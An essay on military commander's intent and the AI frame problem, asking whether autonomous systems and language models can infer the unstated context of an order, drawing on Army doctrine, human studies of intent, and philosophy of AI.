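# Tacit context and the frame problem: can machines grasp a commander's intent?

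## Commander's intent and what it leaves unsaid

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. A military commander issues it with an order so that subordinates can still act usefully when the plan no longer fits the situation. Commanders deliberately keep it brief, and subordinates fill in the rest from training, habit and a sense of what matters. When all goes well, nobody notices how much subordinates filled in.

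Armies want to give orders to uncrewed vehicles and planning software, so it is now a practical question whether a machine could fill in what an order leaves unsaid. Sceptics argue that it could not, because the background to an order is too large and too dependent on judgment for anyone to write down. They expect a machine that works from written instructions to go wrong in situations the instructions don't cover. Their argument draws on the frame problem, a puzzle from logic and artificial intelligence about how a reasoner can ignore what is irrelevant without first examining it, and on philosophical work about tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. Others reply that software trained on very large bodies of text and other data has already learned much of this background without anyone writing it out as instructions.

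### Mission command

Commander's intent is part of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as an approach to command that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The argument for it is that a battle involves more decisions than one person can follow, and that the officer on the spot often has a better view of events than the headquarters that wrote the plan.

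An intent statement may contain a purpose, some key tasks and an end state. The purpose explains how the operation serves the larger plan of the commander above. Key tasks are those the force as a whole must carry out, such as holding a particular piece of ground. The end state describes how the commander wants the friendly force to stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population when the operation finishes. Commanders write the statement themselves. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, and the U.S. Army warns that anything beyond a brief paragraph is probably too long.

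The orders that go with it are also brief. A mission order states the result the commander wants and omits the method. It should never repeat anything that is in a unit's standing procedures or "commonly understood by the force". The gaps in a good order are therefore deliberate. Doctrine requires a commander to leave out what everyone is supposed to know, which works as long as everyone does know it.

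The idea came from Germany. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers argued for decades about how to command large forces over wide areas. Their answer was *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". A commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources for it and a time limit, and left the planning to the subordinate. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, justified this by arguing that no plan holds with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. German regulations codified the method in 1888. Officers had to act on the situation as they saw it, even against earlier instructions. According to the U.S. Army's account, this required subordinates who knew their profession, had practised deciding for themselves and shared a common approach to operations. American doctrine writers, with the German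 model in mind, put commander's intent into the Army's main operations manual in 1982.

In an exchange from the American Civil War that the Army prints as a model, a subordinate fills in what his commander left unsaid. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and push as far as he could into enemy country, damaging war resources on the way. Grant declined to draw up a plan of campaign for him. Six days later Sherman replied with a plan and added a condition of his own, that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. In the passage the Army quotes from his letter, Grant does not ask for this. He says only that he means all parts of the army to work together. Sherman presumably worked out the rest from what any experienced general knew, that an enemy can move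 troops from a quiet front to another.

### Explicit and implicit intent

Two Canadian defence researchers, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, divide what Sherman understood into explicit and implicit intent. They define intent as "an aim or purpose along with all of its associated connotations". Explicit intent is what a commander has said or written, including answers to questions and standing procedures. Implicit intent consists of the expectations, values and beliefs that the commander does not state but assumes subordinates share. Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), a collection of military research, contains the fullest discussion of the distinction and some pointed criticism of it.

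Pigeau and McCann picture intent as a pyramid. Explicit intent is the small tip. Below it is implicit intent, which consists of expectations that come from personal experience, then from military doctrine and tradition, and at the base from national culture, including its moral values. The layers widen towards the bottom because Pigeau and McCann think the lower ones have more influence. People have *common intent* to the extent that they share the explicit part and the implicit part that is relevant to the operation. In their theory, the quality of command depends directly on how much people share.

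The theory is attractive, but nobody has properly tested it. David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski, who are sympathetic to it, point out in their chapter of Stouffer and Farley that there is no prior evidence for the neat ordering of the layers, which overlap anyway. They also see a risk of circularity. If researchers infer common intent from a team's good coordination, they cannot then use common intent to explain that coordination. The theory needs a way to measure shared background independently of the success that background is supposed to produce.

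The theory implies that people who share less implicit intent need more explicit intent to reach the same common understanding. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, takes this point from an earlier study by Bryant and colleagues. They were worried about joint forces, whose members come from different services and have different habits. A machine that shared none of the background would be the limiting case. Its commander would have to spell out everything, which would make the statement of intent far longer than the usual brief paragraph.

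There is some evidence that staff who share less background with their commander are worse at recognising what the commander does not want. In a large multinational headquarters exercise, the researcher Andrew Leggatt gave more than 100 staff short statements and asked them to mark each as true or false of their commander's intent. Staff in the non-English-speaking countries did worse than the others but were just as confident. Leggatt attributed this to language, so the result is weak evidence about implicit intent. Among the staff teams, those closest to the commander in the organisation did best because they were better at rejecting false statements; the teams were equally good at recognising true ones. Keith Stewart, who reviews the exercise in Stouffer and Farley, suggests that this is because commanders use orders to describe what they want. A subordinate who has to recognise what the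 commander does not want therefore has little text to go on and must draw on implicit intent.

Stewart offers this as a hypothesis, but studies of real intent statements are consistent with it. The psychologist Gary Klein looked for "anti-goals", outcomes the commander wished to avoid, in 35 US Army statements and found them in five. Holder reports that Klein's wider collection of 97 statements ranged from 21 to 484 words, and that many departed from doctrine in content and structure.

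### An order to secure a bridge

Suppose a brigade commander sends an autonomous ground unit, a group of armed vehicles with no crew, ahead of the main force at night. Its order is to "secure the bridge by 0600 so that the brigade can cross". This is a decent order by the Army's standards because it gives a task, a time and a purpose, and leaves the method open.

The order leaves out the requirement that the bridge still be able to carry tanks afterward. A unit that shells the roadway to drive off the defenders has secured the bridge, in the sense that no enemy holds it, but has ruined the crossing. The order also leaves out the possibility that civilians are on the bridge, fleeing the fighting. And headquarters may cancel the crossing at 0400, in which case a unit that attacks at 0530 would lose vehicles and perhaps lives for nothing. Each of these is an *unstated condition*, a fact or requirement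 that an instruction leaves out but that decides whether an action serves its purpose.

These omissions differ in whether the unit can infer them from the order's stated purpose. Anyone who knows that the brigade has tanks, and roughly what a tank weighs, can work out the first from the words "so that the brigade can cross", since the bridge must bear that weight. The unit can't infer from the purpose that it must spare the civilians, because tanks can cross a bridge that someone has cleared by killing everyone on it. The objection to doing so comes from the law of war and from the values at the bottom of Pigeau and McCann's pyramid. Some of that is explicit elsewhere, for instance in the rules of engagement, but these hardly settle how long to wait for a stalled bus when the deadline is ten minutes away. If the crossing is cancelled, the wording of the order stays the same but the reason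 for it disappears, and the unit has to recognise that a message about the brigade also affects its orders for the bridge. Even then the right response is uncertain, since the commander may want the bridge for something else tomorrow.

A careful staff officer could add all three to the order. But the enemy may also have wired explosives to a pier, the bridge may already be down while a ford upstream would serve the brigade just as well, or a friendly patrol may be coming back across at 0545. Including these too would make the order too long for any subordinate to remember, and it is hard to see where the officer would stop adding to it.

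### How well officers read their commanders

The unstated part of an order causes trouble between people too. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel, measured how much in an experiment described in his paper *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000). Four active-duty battalions took part (two armour, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry), with four company commanders from each. The battalion commanders received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including statements of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, and briefed them to their battalion commander.

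This last step is a form of *back brief*, the standard check on whether a subordinate has understood the commander's intent. The subordinate explains the task and the plan for it in his or her own words so that the commander can catch a misreading early. All sixteen company commanders had done this before the test began.

An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something had blocked the companies from carrying out their assigned missions, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the second, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. In both situations, the plan no longer applied but the intent did, and the intent statement held enough information to guide a response. Each battalion commander first explained what he expected the company commanders to do. The company commanders then gave their own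 answers, and the battalion commander compared them with his expectations.

Sixteen officers each responded to two reports, which gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 percent. Shattuck thought this count was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had reached the expected answer by misinterpreting the information. In three others, the two decisions were substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted the response because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the count falls to 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

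The strict count may treat some successes as failures. Stewart objects that the battalion commanders were apparently comparing plans, when mission command requires only that a subordinate stay within the intent. It leaves the method open because two officers can serve the same purpose in different ways. On this reading, the three "right lines" cases and some of the 15 declared mismatches could be successes. The experiment shows that company commanders often failed to do what their superior predicted, but how often they failed to serve his purpose is less certain.

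However, some of the failures were clearly real. One officer decided to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank as it moved. Others waited for more information, or overlooked what they had been told about enemy units. A few stuck to their assigned mission when a major event next to them endangered the whole battalion's purpose. In some episodes, the commander and the subordinate meant different things by a standard term such as "delay". Mission orders omit the meanings of such terms because the force commonly understands them.

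The officers who succeeded began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. The unsuccessful officers generally did not refer to the intent statement. This difference, at least in this experiment, is a problem for the view that the written part of intent is only a small part of it.

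Shattuck found no link between how long the company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders, which ranged from one week to 21 months, and how well they matched those commanders' intent. This counts against the idea that two people come to understand each other's purposes simply by serving together. It also casts some doubt on the broader view that shared history builds implicit intent, but does not refute it. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a modest effect, and all of them had spent years learning from the same army's schools and manuals, so the experiment could not show how much that common background matters.

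Deliberate discussion may teach subordinates a commander's intent better than time does. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) starts from the observation that two commanders could issue identical intent statements and mean quite different things. In the study, 166 soldiers in 49 small teams talked through invented situations for about an hour. Each team's leader asked a series of "what if" questions and discussed the reasons behind the answers. Afterwards the subordinates' responses matched the leader's more closely than before, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. The evidence is modest, because the study had no comparison group and some of the teams were randomly formed for the day. It does suggest why the back briefs in Shattuck's battalions failed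 to prevent the later mismatches. A back brief shows that an officer has understood the plan, but the situation reports described cases where the plan had failed, which are the cases "what if" questions cover.

What a commander writes also matters. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) ran an experiment with a simulated law-enforcement task, described in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*. They measured how far participants shared an interpretation of the leader's intent by having them rank courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out a mission. Some intent statements prescribed particular courses of action. Others gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost, and left participants to infer the choice. According to Holder, the priorities produced both closer agreement and better adaptation when circumstances changed. Unlike a prescribed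 action, a priority can still be used to rank the options in a situation that the commander didn't imagine. In the bridge order, a line such as "an intact bridge matters more than the deadline" would cover many of the cases that a staff officer would otherwise have to list.

### The argument against machines

The sceptical case depends on the word *specification*, which here means any explicit statement of what a machine should do, whether as rules, as goals and constraints, or as a score to maximise.

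1. What a commander intends by an order depends on background that the order does not state.
2. Picking out what is relevant in that background, in a given situation, takes judgment.
3. No specification exhausts the background.
4. Therefore a machine that works from a specification will fail where the specification is silent.

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute, since the Army builds it into its instructions for writing orders. Shattuck's unsuccessful officers provide some support for premise 2. They had the order, the intent statement and a professional education, yet several did not use the relevant part of what they had. Premise 3 is a much stronger claim, and the military studies do not establish it. Even if a staff officer cannot see where to stop the list for the bridge, the list may still be finite. A specification also does not have to be a list, as the experiment on priorities shows.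 A defender of premise 3 would answer that somebody still has to recognise that a given priority applies to a stalled bus, which leads back to premise 2.

The conclusion also needs a human standard of comparison. Trained officers matched their commander's expectations in about half of the episodes, or a third on the strict count. People also sometimes fail when their instructions don't cover a situation, so the argument counts against using machines only if machines would fail more often than people, or in worse ways.

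The last step is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that a machine's only source of background is its specification. That was a fair working assumption for the robots of 2017. Holder did not expect a robot in the near term to need, or be able to use, much implicit knowledge, and thought that people would have to code whatever it did need as rules, though he saw machine learning as a way for robots to adapt to situations that nobody had programmed. Learned models, of which language models are the main example, get their behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Such a model may receive the bridge order in the same eleven words as any other machine, but it interprets them using whatever it has retained from training about tanks, bridges, refugees and cancelled plans. The conclusion therefore does not follow for learned models, even if all three premises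 are true.

Jensen and Kwon (2025) argue in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* that mission command can extend to machines only if soldiers and software share the same "contextual reference points". A soldier could then pass a commander's intent on to an autonomous swarm. They want the Army to keep a continually updated inventory of these reference points as data, and to create new forums that serve human-machine teams as map exercises and wargames have long served officers. The proposal assumes that data can give a machine this shared background, which the sceptics doubt.

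## The frame problem, from logic to relevance

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, in a paper about how a machine could use logic to reason about actions. They wanted a program to store its knowledge as sentences in logic and to prove what an action would do before taking it. In one example, they tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their sentences didn't guarantee that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They had to add that as an extra assumption, and they saw that a longer plan would need many more.

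The *narrow frame problem* is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the wider *relevance problem* of how a reasoner picks out what matters without first examining everything that does not. The sceptical argument about commander's intent depends on the relevance problem. This section covers the narrow problem first because logicians have largely solved it, and their solution fails in the kind of situation that commander's intent is meant for.

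### Two rules for a bridge

Suppose the autonomous unit has to sweep the bridge for mines and then drive to the far bank. Its designers write one rule for the effect of each action, on the pattern of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*:

- Demined(b) holds after Sweep(b)
- At(u, p) holds after Move(u, p)

Two rules describe the effects of actions: a bridge is free of mines after a sweep, and a unit is at a place after moving there. Suppose a unit sweeps the bridge and then moves to the far bank. Anyone would conclude that the unit is now on the far bank and that the bridge is still free of mines, but only the unit's position follows from the rules. Neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a unit puts mines back on a bridge, and in logic a possibility remains open unless some statement excludes it.

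The obvious repair is to add statements that close these possibilities. Logicians call them *frame axioms*:

- Demined(b) holds after Move(u, p) if Demined(b) held beforehand
- At(u, p) holds after Sweep(b) if At(u, p) held beforehand

Now both conclusions follow. But the brigade also needs the bridge to carry tanks, so the designers add a third property, Intact(b). Neither action affects it, so it needs two more frame axioms. Two actions and three properties make six action-property pairs. In two of them the action changes the property, and the other four need frame axioms.

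M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and almost all of them need a frame axiom because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A modest description of a battlefield, with 50 actions and 400 properties, has 20,000 pairs. If each action changes five properties, 250 of the pairs are effects and the other 19,750 need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in a set of lecture slides, double the usual count because each of these pairs needs one axiom for when the property is true and another for when it is false. One of their examples is that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

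A single frame axiom isn't hard to write, but a program needs a great many of them, has to reason with all of them quickly, and needs several hundred more for every new action.

### Reasoning by default

People seem to manage with one general assumption, that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. A program that could use this assumption would need no frame axioms. But classical logic cannot express it, because classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. The assumption has an open-ended list of exceptions, and a reasoner who relies on it must be able to withdraw a conclusion on learning of one. For example, if the unit drags a damaged mine plough back across the bridge, the bridge may no longer be free of mines.

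Around 1980 several researchers built *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In McCarthy's version, a fact that holds before an event still holds afterward unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. The logic then rules out any description of the world with more abnormality than the axioms require.

In 1986 Hanks and McDermott tried this on a simple story in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. The story became famous as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a living person. Under the axioms, loading a gun makes it loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills and is therefore abnormal with respect to staying alive. Everything else persists by default, so the gun should stay loaded during the wait and the person should die.

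The logic allows that outcome, in which the only abnormality is that the shot ends the person's life. But it also allows an outcome in which the person survives and the only abnormality is that the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. The logic gives no reason to prefer either outcome, so it implies only that the person ends up alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result in three different logics, one of which McDermott had helped invent. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring descriptions in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, since the shot comes after the wait. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Their larger complaint was that people were working out the right answer for themselves and then looking for a technical criterion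 that produced it.

### One axiom for each property

Batusov (2020), in *EECS 3401 Lecture 16*, asks students whether a program could generate the frame axioms mechanically from a complete set of effect rules. Raymond Reiter had shown in 1991 that it could, without using defaults at all. For each property, the designers collect every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false. They then write a single *successor state axiom*:

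F(x, do(a, s)) ⇔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

Here s is a situation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in it, and F is a property of some object x. The symbol γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ for the conditions under which it makes F false. So F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or F held already and the action did not make it false. For the bridge, the axiom might read:

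Intact(b) holds after action a if and only if a is Repair(b), or Intact(b) held beforehand and a is not Demolish(b).

From this a program can prove that the bridge is still intact after a sweep, a move or any other action except demolition. The battlefield description needs 400 of these axioms, one for each property, instead of nearly 20,000 frame axioms. This also solves the Yale shooting problem. The axiom for a loaded gun would list unloading and firing as the only ways for it to stop being loaded, so a program could prove that the gun is still loaded after waiting.

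Using "if and only if" assumes that the known effect rules cover every way the change in question can come about. Logicians call this a completeness assumption. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, Schubert calls Reiter's method elegant and useful, and notes that it is for cases where this assumption holds.

Researchers have since found several workable solutions to the narrow frame problem and extended them to harder cases, such as simultaneous actions and actions with uncertain results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as "more-or-less solved". Researchers who build robots without using logic rarely encounter it. Logicians overcame the difficulty of listing everything that an action leaves unchanged, and they did so decades ago, so it is not a good reason to claim that machines cannot follow orders.

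### Side effects and endless preconditions

Actions also have indirect effects, and describing these is the *ramification problem*. Suppose the designers write a rule for shelling the bridge that states only that the defenders leave. The shells also break the roadway, but the axiom for Intact(b) mentions only demolition. The program will then prove that the bridge survives the shelling and recommend shelling it, which ruins the crossing.

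The designers could add the broken roadway to the effects of shelling, then to those of bombing, ramming and so on. Writing general constraints about how the parts of the world depend on each other takes less work, but these constraints cause another difficulty. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) gives the example of a power plant's water supply. If the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a tank called the header. When somebody turns the pump on, a program that looks for the smallest change consistent with this constraint finds three possible changes: water is now entering the header, the power supply has failed, or the pump has failed. All three satisfy the constraint, though no engineer would expect switching on a pump to break it.

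McIlraith solves this by reading each constraint in one direction, from cause to effect, so that turning on the pump can change the water and nothing else. A program can then translate the constraints into successor state axioms. This works for descriptions in which the dependencies never run in a circle, and she argues that such descriptions are common.

The *qualification problem* concerns what must be true for an action to work. Move(u, p) puts the unit at p only if it has fuel, its tracks are sound, the road is open, and so on. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways their telephone call could fail, including a torn-out page and an inked-over number, and admitted they could think of as many more as they liked. Default reasoning helps by letting a program assume the call will go through unless it has information to the contrary, but the program must still recognise that information as a reason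 the call would fail.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett retells a story of McCarthy's about a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and later he objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or have no oars. The puzzle's wording rules out none of this, but a sensible person assumes that the puzzle contains only what it mentions.

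A program that treats everything unmentioned as absent would solve McCarthy's puzzle, but in a military operation that assumption would often be a mistake. Commander's intent is supposed to let an officer notice an unmentioned ford upstream and see that the brigade could use it. The program would miss the ford. Whether to look beyond the wording depends on the kind of task, which the wording may not reveal.

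### Properties that nobody listed

All these solutions start from a list of properties and actions that the designers drew up in advance. Suppose a loose barge hits and damages one of the bridge's piers. If the designers never thought of barges, the axiom for Intact(b) does not mention them, and the program can still prove that the bridge is intact. This false conclusion depends on the completeness assumption, which the designers added to make the description short enough to use. Without it, the program could not prove either that the bridge was intact or that it was not.

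A camera might show that the roadway has sagged, but the program would then have to resolve a contradiction that none of its rules explain. The designers can add a rule about barges afterward, and the next version will handle them, but this won't help the operation in which the barge hit the pier.

Even the assumption that most things stay the same depends on the choice of properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge on or off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic can express this in a line, so it is no technical obstacle. Designers would leave fridgeons out of a real program, but they would be relying on their own sense of which properties are worth having. Some useful military properties behave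 in much the same way. When an enemy gun battery moves forward a few kilometres, "within range of enemy artillery" may become true of a whole brigade at once, although the brigade has not moved, and any commander would want that property included.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduces the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1's memory contains the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but its program does not infer that the bomb will come out with the battery.

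The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn, and the bomb explodes before it finishes. So they build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list to ignore, until its bomb explodes too.

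R1 fails because of the ramification problem, and a constraint about objects on wagons would prevent the failure. R2D1's problem is deeper, because a program must examine an implication before labeling it irrelevant, and the label was meant to make that unnecessary. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had noticed a similar problem with logic. An axiom about relevance can only add conclusions, so a program that has one still derives everything it did before, plus statements about what is irrelevant. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without examining it all first.

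More knowledge would not help R1D1. Dennett imagines giving it the exact probability of every effect of every action, such as 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon and 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants. R1D1 still has to find the figure about the bomb in time. Likewise, a machine could store every field manual and still fail to use the one sentence it needed at the bridge. The relevance problem is therefore separate from the problem of learning what to expect, and a learned model's background knowledge does not solve it by itself.

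The story is a thought experiment about one kind of design, in which a robot stores its knowledge as sentences and deduces what to do. Some real robots of that kind worked. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI, could go through all its frame axioms because its surroundings contained so little to keep track of.

### When to stop thinking

Fodor argued that no simple filter could solve the problem, because anything may turn out to be relevant to anything else. He compared everyday reasoning to science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. Nobody can say in advance which facts will matter to the consequences of an action. A dam release forty kilometres upstream affects whether tanks can use the ford. A religious festival in the next town may explain why buses are on the bridge at five in the morning.

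If so, it is hard to see how a reasoner could know that it had considered enough. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Drew McDermott, who helped devise the Yale shooting problem, thought the frame problem was less of a threat to AI than Fodor supposed. Most programs of the time used what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They updated only the parts of their description of the world that an action was known to affect and left the rest unchanged. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. It updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but does not check whether there was a spoon in the cup. With this strategy, a machine doesn't have to go through its whole memory every time it moves an arm. But the strategy doesn't help when an overlooked detail matters, such as the spoon in the cup or the bomb on the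 wagon.

McDermott's other reply was that people miss things too. A beginner at chess can see the whole board and knows all the rules, but still fails to foresee the loss of his queen. Dennett agrees that intelligent people constantly overlook flaws in their plans that look obvious afterward, for instance when they try to move a piano. He suggests that they stay out of trouble partly by remembering stories of other people's mistakes and by checking often how things are going. Several of Shattuck's company commanders overlooked enemy units they had been told about, but nobody concludes from this that officers cannot grasp intent.

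By this standard, a machine needs to stop at a sensible point, even if it doesn't know that it has considered everything. The theory of bounded rationality, which began with the economist Herbert Simon, studies how a reasoner with limited time and computing power can do that, usually with rules of thumb that work well enough. A deadline of 0600 in a unit's orders at least partly solves Hamlet's problem by limiting how long the unit can deliberate.

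Fodor objected that a rule of thumb limits what a reasoner considers, and deciding where to set that limit is already a judgment about relevance. Saying that people rely on rules of thumb therefore does not explain why they consider the bomb and ignore the elephants.

This seems right as a demand for an explanation, but it is a much weaker reason to expect machines to fail. Trial and error could put a machine's limit in roughly the right place without anyone being able to justify or even describe it. Evolution and upbringing presumably did something similar for people. Fodor wanted a theory of how the mind arrives at its beliefs, and he took the problem to be a fundamental barrier to a computational theory. An army only needs to know how often the limit is in the wrong place and what happens when it is, which it can find out by testing.

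Searching a large memory quickly does not solve Fodor's problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a search engine can find every page mentioning both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of putting the two together. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a design in which no central process has to make that connection. Many specialist processes run in parallel, each determines whether its own information is relevant, and the system combines their contributions. In the autonomous unit, a process that tracked water levels could report the dam release without a request from any other process. This design is promising for familiar kinds of events, but the unit may have no specialist process for an unforeseen one.

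### The regress of contexts

Relevance depends on context. If a robot is making tea, taking the cup out of the cupboard matters because the robot can now fill it. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the same action matters because it uncovers the shelf. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine with a set of rules for each context would still have to recognise which context it was in. It would do so from certain features of the situation, but which features count depends on a wider context, which it would also have to recognise.

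*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) illustrates the argument with a bet on a racehorse. Minsky held that a programmer could put the facts a bettor considers, such as the horse's age and record and the jockey's history, into a structure he called a frame (unrelated to frame axioms). Dreyfus answered that the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood might matter in one race and not in the next, so the program would need another frame to recognise when they mattered, and a further frame to recognise when that one was relevant. He called the result a "regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

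The unit at the bridge would meet the same difficulty. Its designers can easily write a rule for civilians on the bridge, but the rule is harder to apply if forty people approach on foot in the dark who may be refugees or infantry. It would help to know whether they are carrying bundles and whether the front has moved in the past hour. The bundles prove less if this enemy has used refugees as cover before. The designers can write a rule for each of these points, but each rule needs another for when to apply it.

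Programs based on stock situations, such as Minsky's frames, did reasonably well as long as events followed the expected pattern. When events did not, the programs behaved, in Dennett's comparison, like insects that carry on with a fixed routine after it has stopped making sense. They could not recover from their own misreadings, and a designer had to add the new case. In effect, the designers had solved in advance the relevance problems they expected the program to meet.

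A defender of rules can answer that the regress will stop after a few levels. Dreyfus responded that AI had succeeded only in chess and small artificial worlds, where the facts that might matter are fixed from the start. This was a fair comment on the AI of his day, but the limits of those programs do not prove anything about later ones.

A more important limit on the regress is that people constantly recognise contexts in a moment, so something must end it in their case. Dreyfus thought it ends in practical familiarity with the world, which is a skill rather than a set of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he did not explain how this familiarity picks out what is relevant. But he thought a physical mechanism could provide it, and he admired the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's model of the brain, past experience leaves stable patterns of activity, which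 sort new situations by the response they call for without representing them in sentences.

Dreyfus's argument is therefore aimed at machines that recognise contexts by rule. He favoured instead a physical system shaped by its past experience, and a trained neural network resembles such a system in that very general respect. He might not have accepted the comparison. He had already dismissed Rodney Brooks's robots, which also worked without stored descriptions of the world, because they responded only to "fixed isolable features of the environment". The regress argument cannot settle whether a learned model responds to anything more.

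### Whether an algorithm can recognise relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that all living things, including bacteria, can recognise what is relevant to them, and that no algorithm can fully capture how they do it. Their claim about algorithms would cover learned models as well.

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between small worlds and large ones. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a precise definition. Organisms live in a large world, where signals are scarce and ambiguous and new situations keep arising. Before an organism can apply any method, even a rule of thumb, it has to decide what its problem is and which features matter. Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm could not do this. Nobody can list in advance the features that might matter. The features that matter in different situations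 have no common property that a program could test for. And if the program searches for the relevant features, it needs another search to set the limits of the first. They add that relevance depends on having goals. An organism has its own goals because it must keep rebuilding itself or die, whereas a machine has only the goals someone has given it.

They extend this to machine learning, writing that an algorithm always works inside a framework that a programmer has provided, even if only indirectly and implicitly. The word "implicitly" makes the claim hard to test. If whatever a trained model does in a new situation counts as implicitly built in by its makers, then no behaviour, however apt, could be evidence against the claim.

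The point about goals is also weaker for a military machine than for an artificial organism. The order gives the unit at the bridge the commander's goal, and the unit has to work out what matters to it. Staff officers do this every day for operations they would not have chosen themselves. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that officers manage it only because they care about something themselves, and so know what it means for something to matter. That may be true, but it would need a separate argument.

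They concede that algorithms can mimic the recognition of relevance, and deny only that an algorithm could capture the process completely. A commander would be content with a good enough imitation, but would want to know where it fails. Their theory suggests that it should fail in situations outside the framework its training provided, though they do not say how far outside or how often.

Few people have replied directly to the paper. The blogger amahury, in a review also called *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that it relies on classical notions of computation and ignores unconventional ways of processing information, which might solve the relevance problem and still count as computing. Even if this is right, it does not help today's learned models much, because they run on conventional computers. Jaeger and colleagues discuss a more relevant rival, *predictive processing*,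 which treats an organism as constantly predicting its sensory input and adjusting how much weight it gives each signal according to the errors. They object that this theory takes the organism's goals for granted, though this is a smaller fault when the theory is applied to a machine under orders.

### Rule systems and other machines

The regress of contexts gives some support to the sceptics' premise that no specification can capture all the background to an order, a premise the military studies left open. Dreyfus's reasoning suggests that recognising which facts apply is a greater obstacle than the number of facts. Even if a staff officer wrote down every fact that bears on the bridge, the unit would still have to recognise which of them applied at 0545, and further sentences about when to apply them would raise the same question. This is a good reason to expect failures from a machine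 that works only from explicit rules when it meets situations its designers did not foresee.

It does not follow that every machine will fail in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosophical problem as one about "language-like representations of the sort used in classical AI", and the regress starts only if the machine uses rules. In a language model, numbers set during training determine how strongly each part of an order affects the result, through a mechanism called attention, so the model does not look up a rule to find out which words matter. Some philosophers have argued that the frame problem still arises for neural networks. Dennett, who wrote before language models existed, thought that it arose for everyone, including people.

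The part of the frame problem that plainly carries over to learned models is the one Dennett illustrated with R1, which had the fact about the bomb in its memory but failed to apply it. A model may be able to state, when asked, that shellfire can bring down a bridge and that tanks need a strong one, and still recommend shelling the defenders off the bridge. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, found that several commercial models were consistently good at sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones for a walk to a library, but the question listed the facts.

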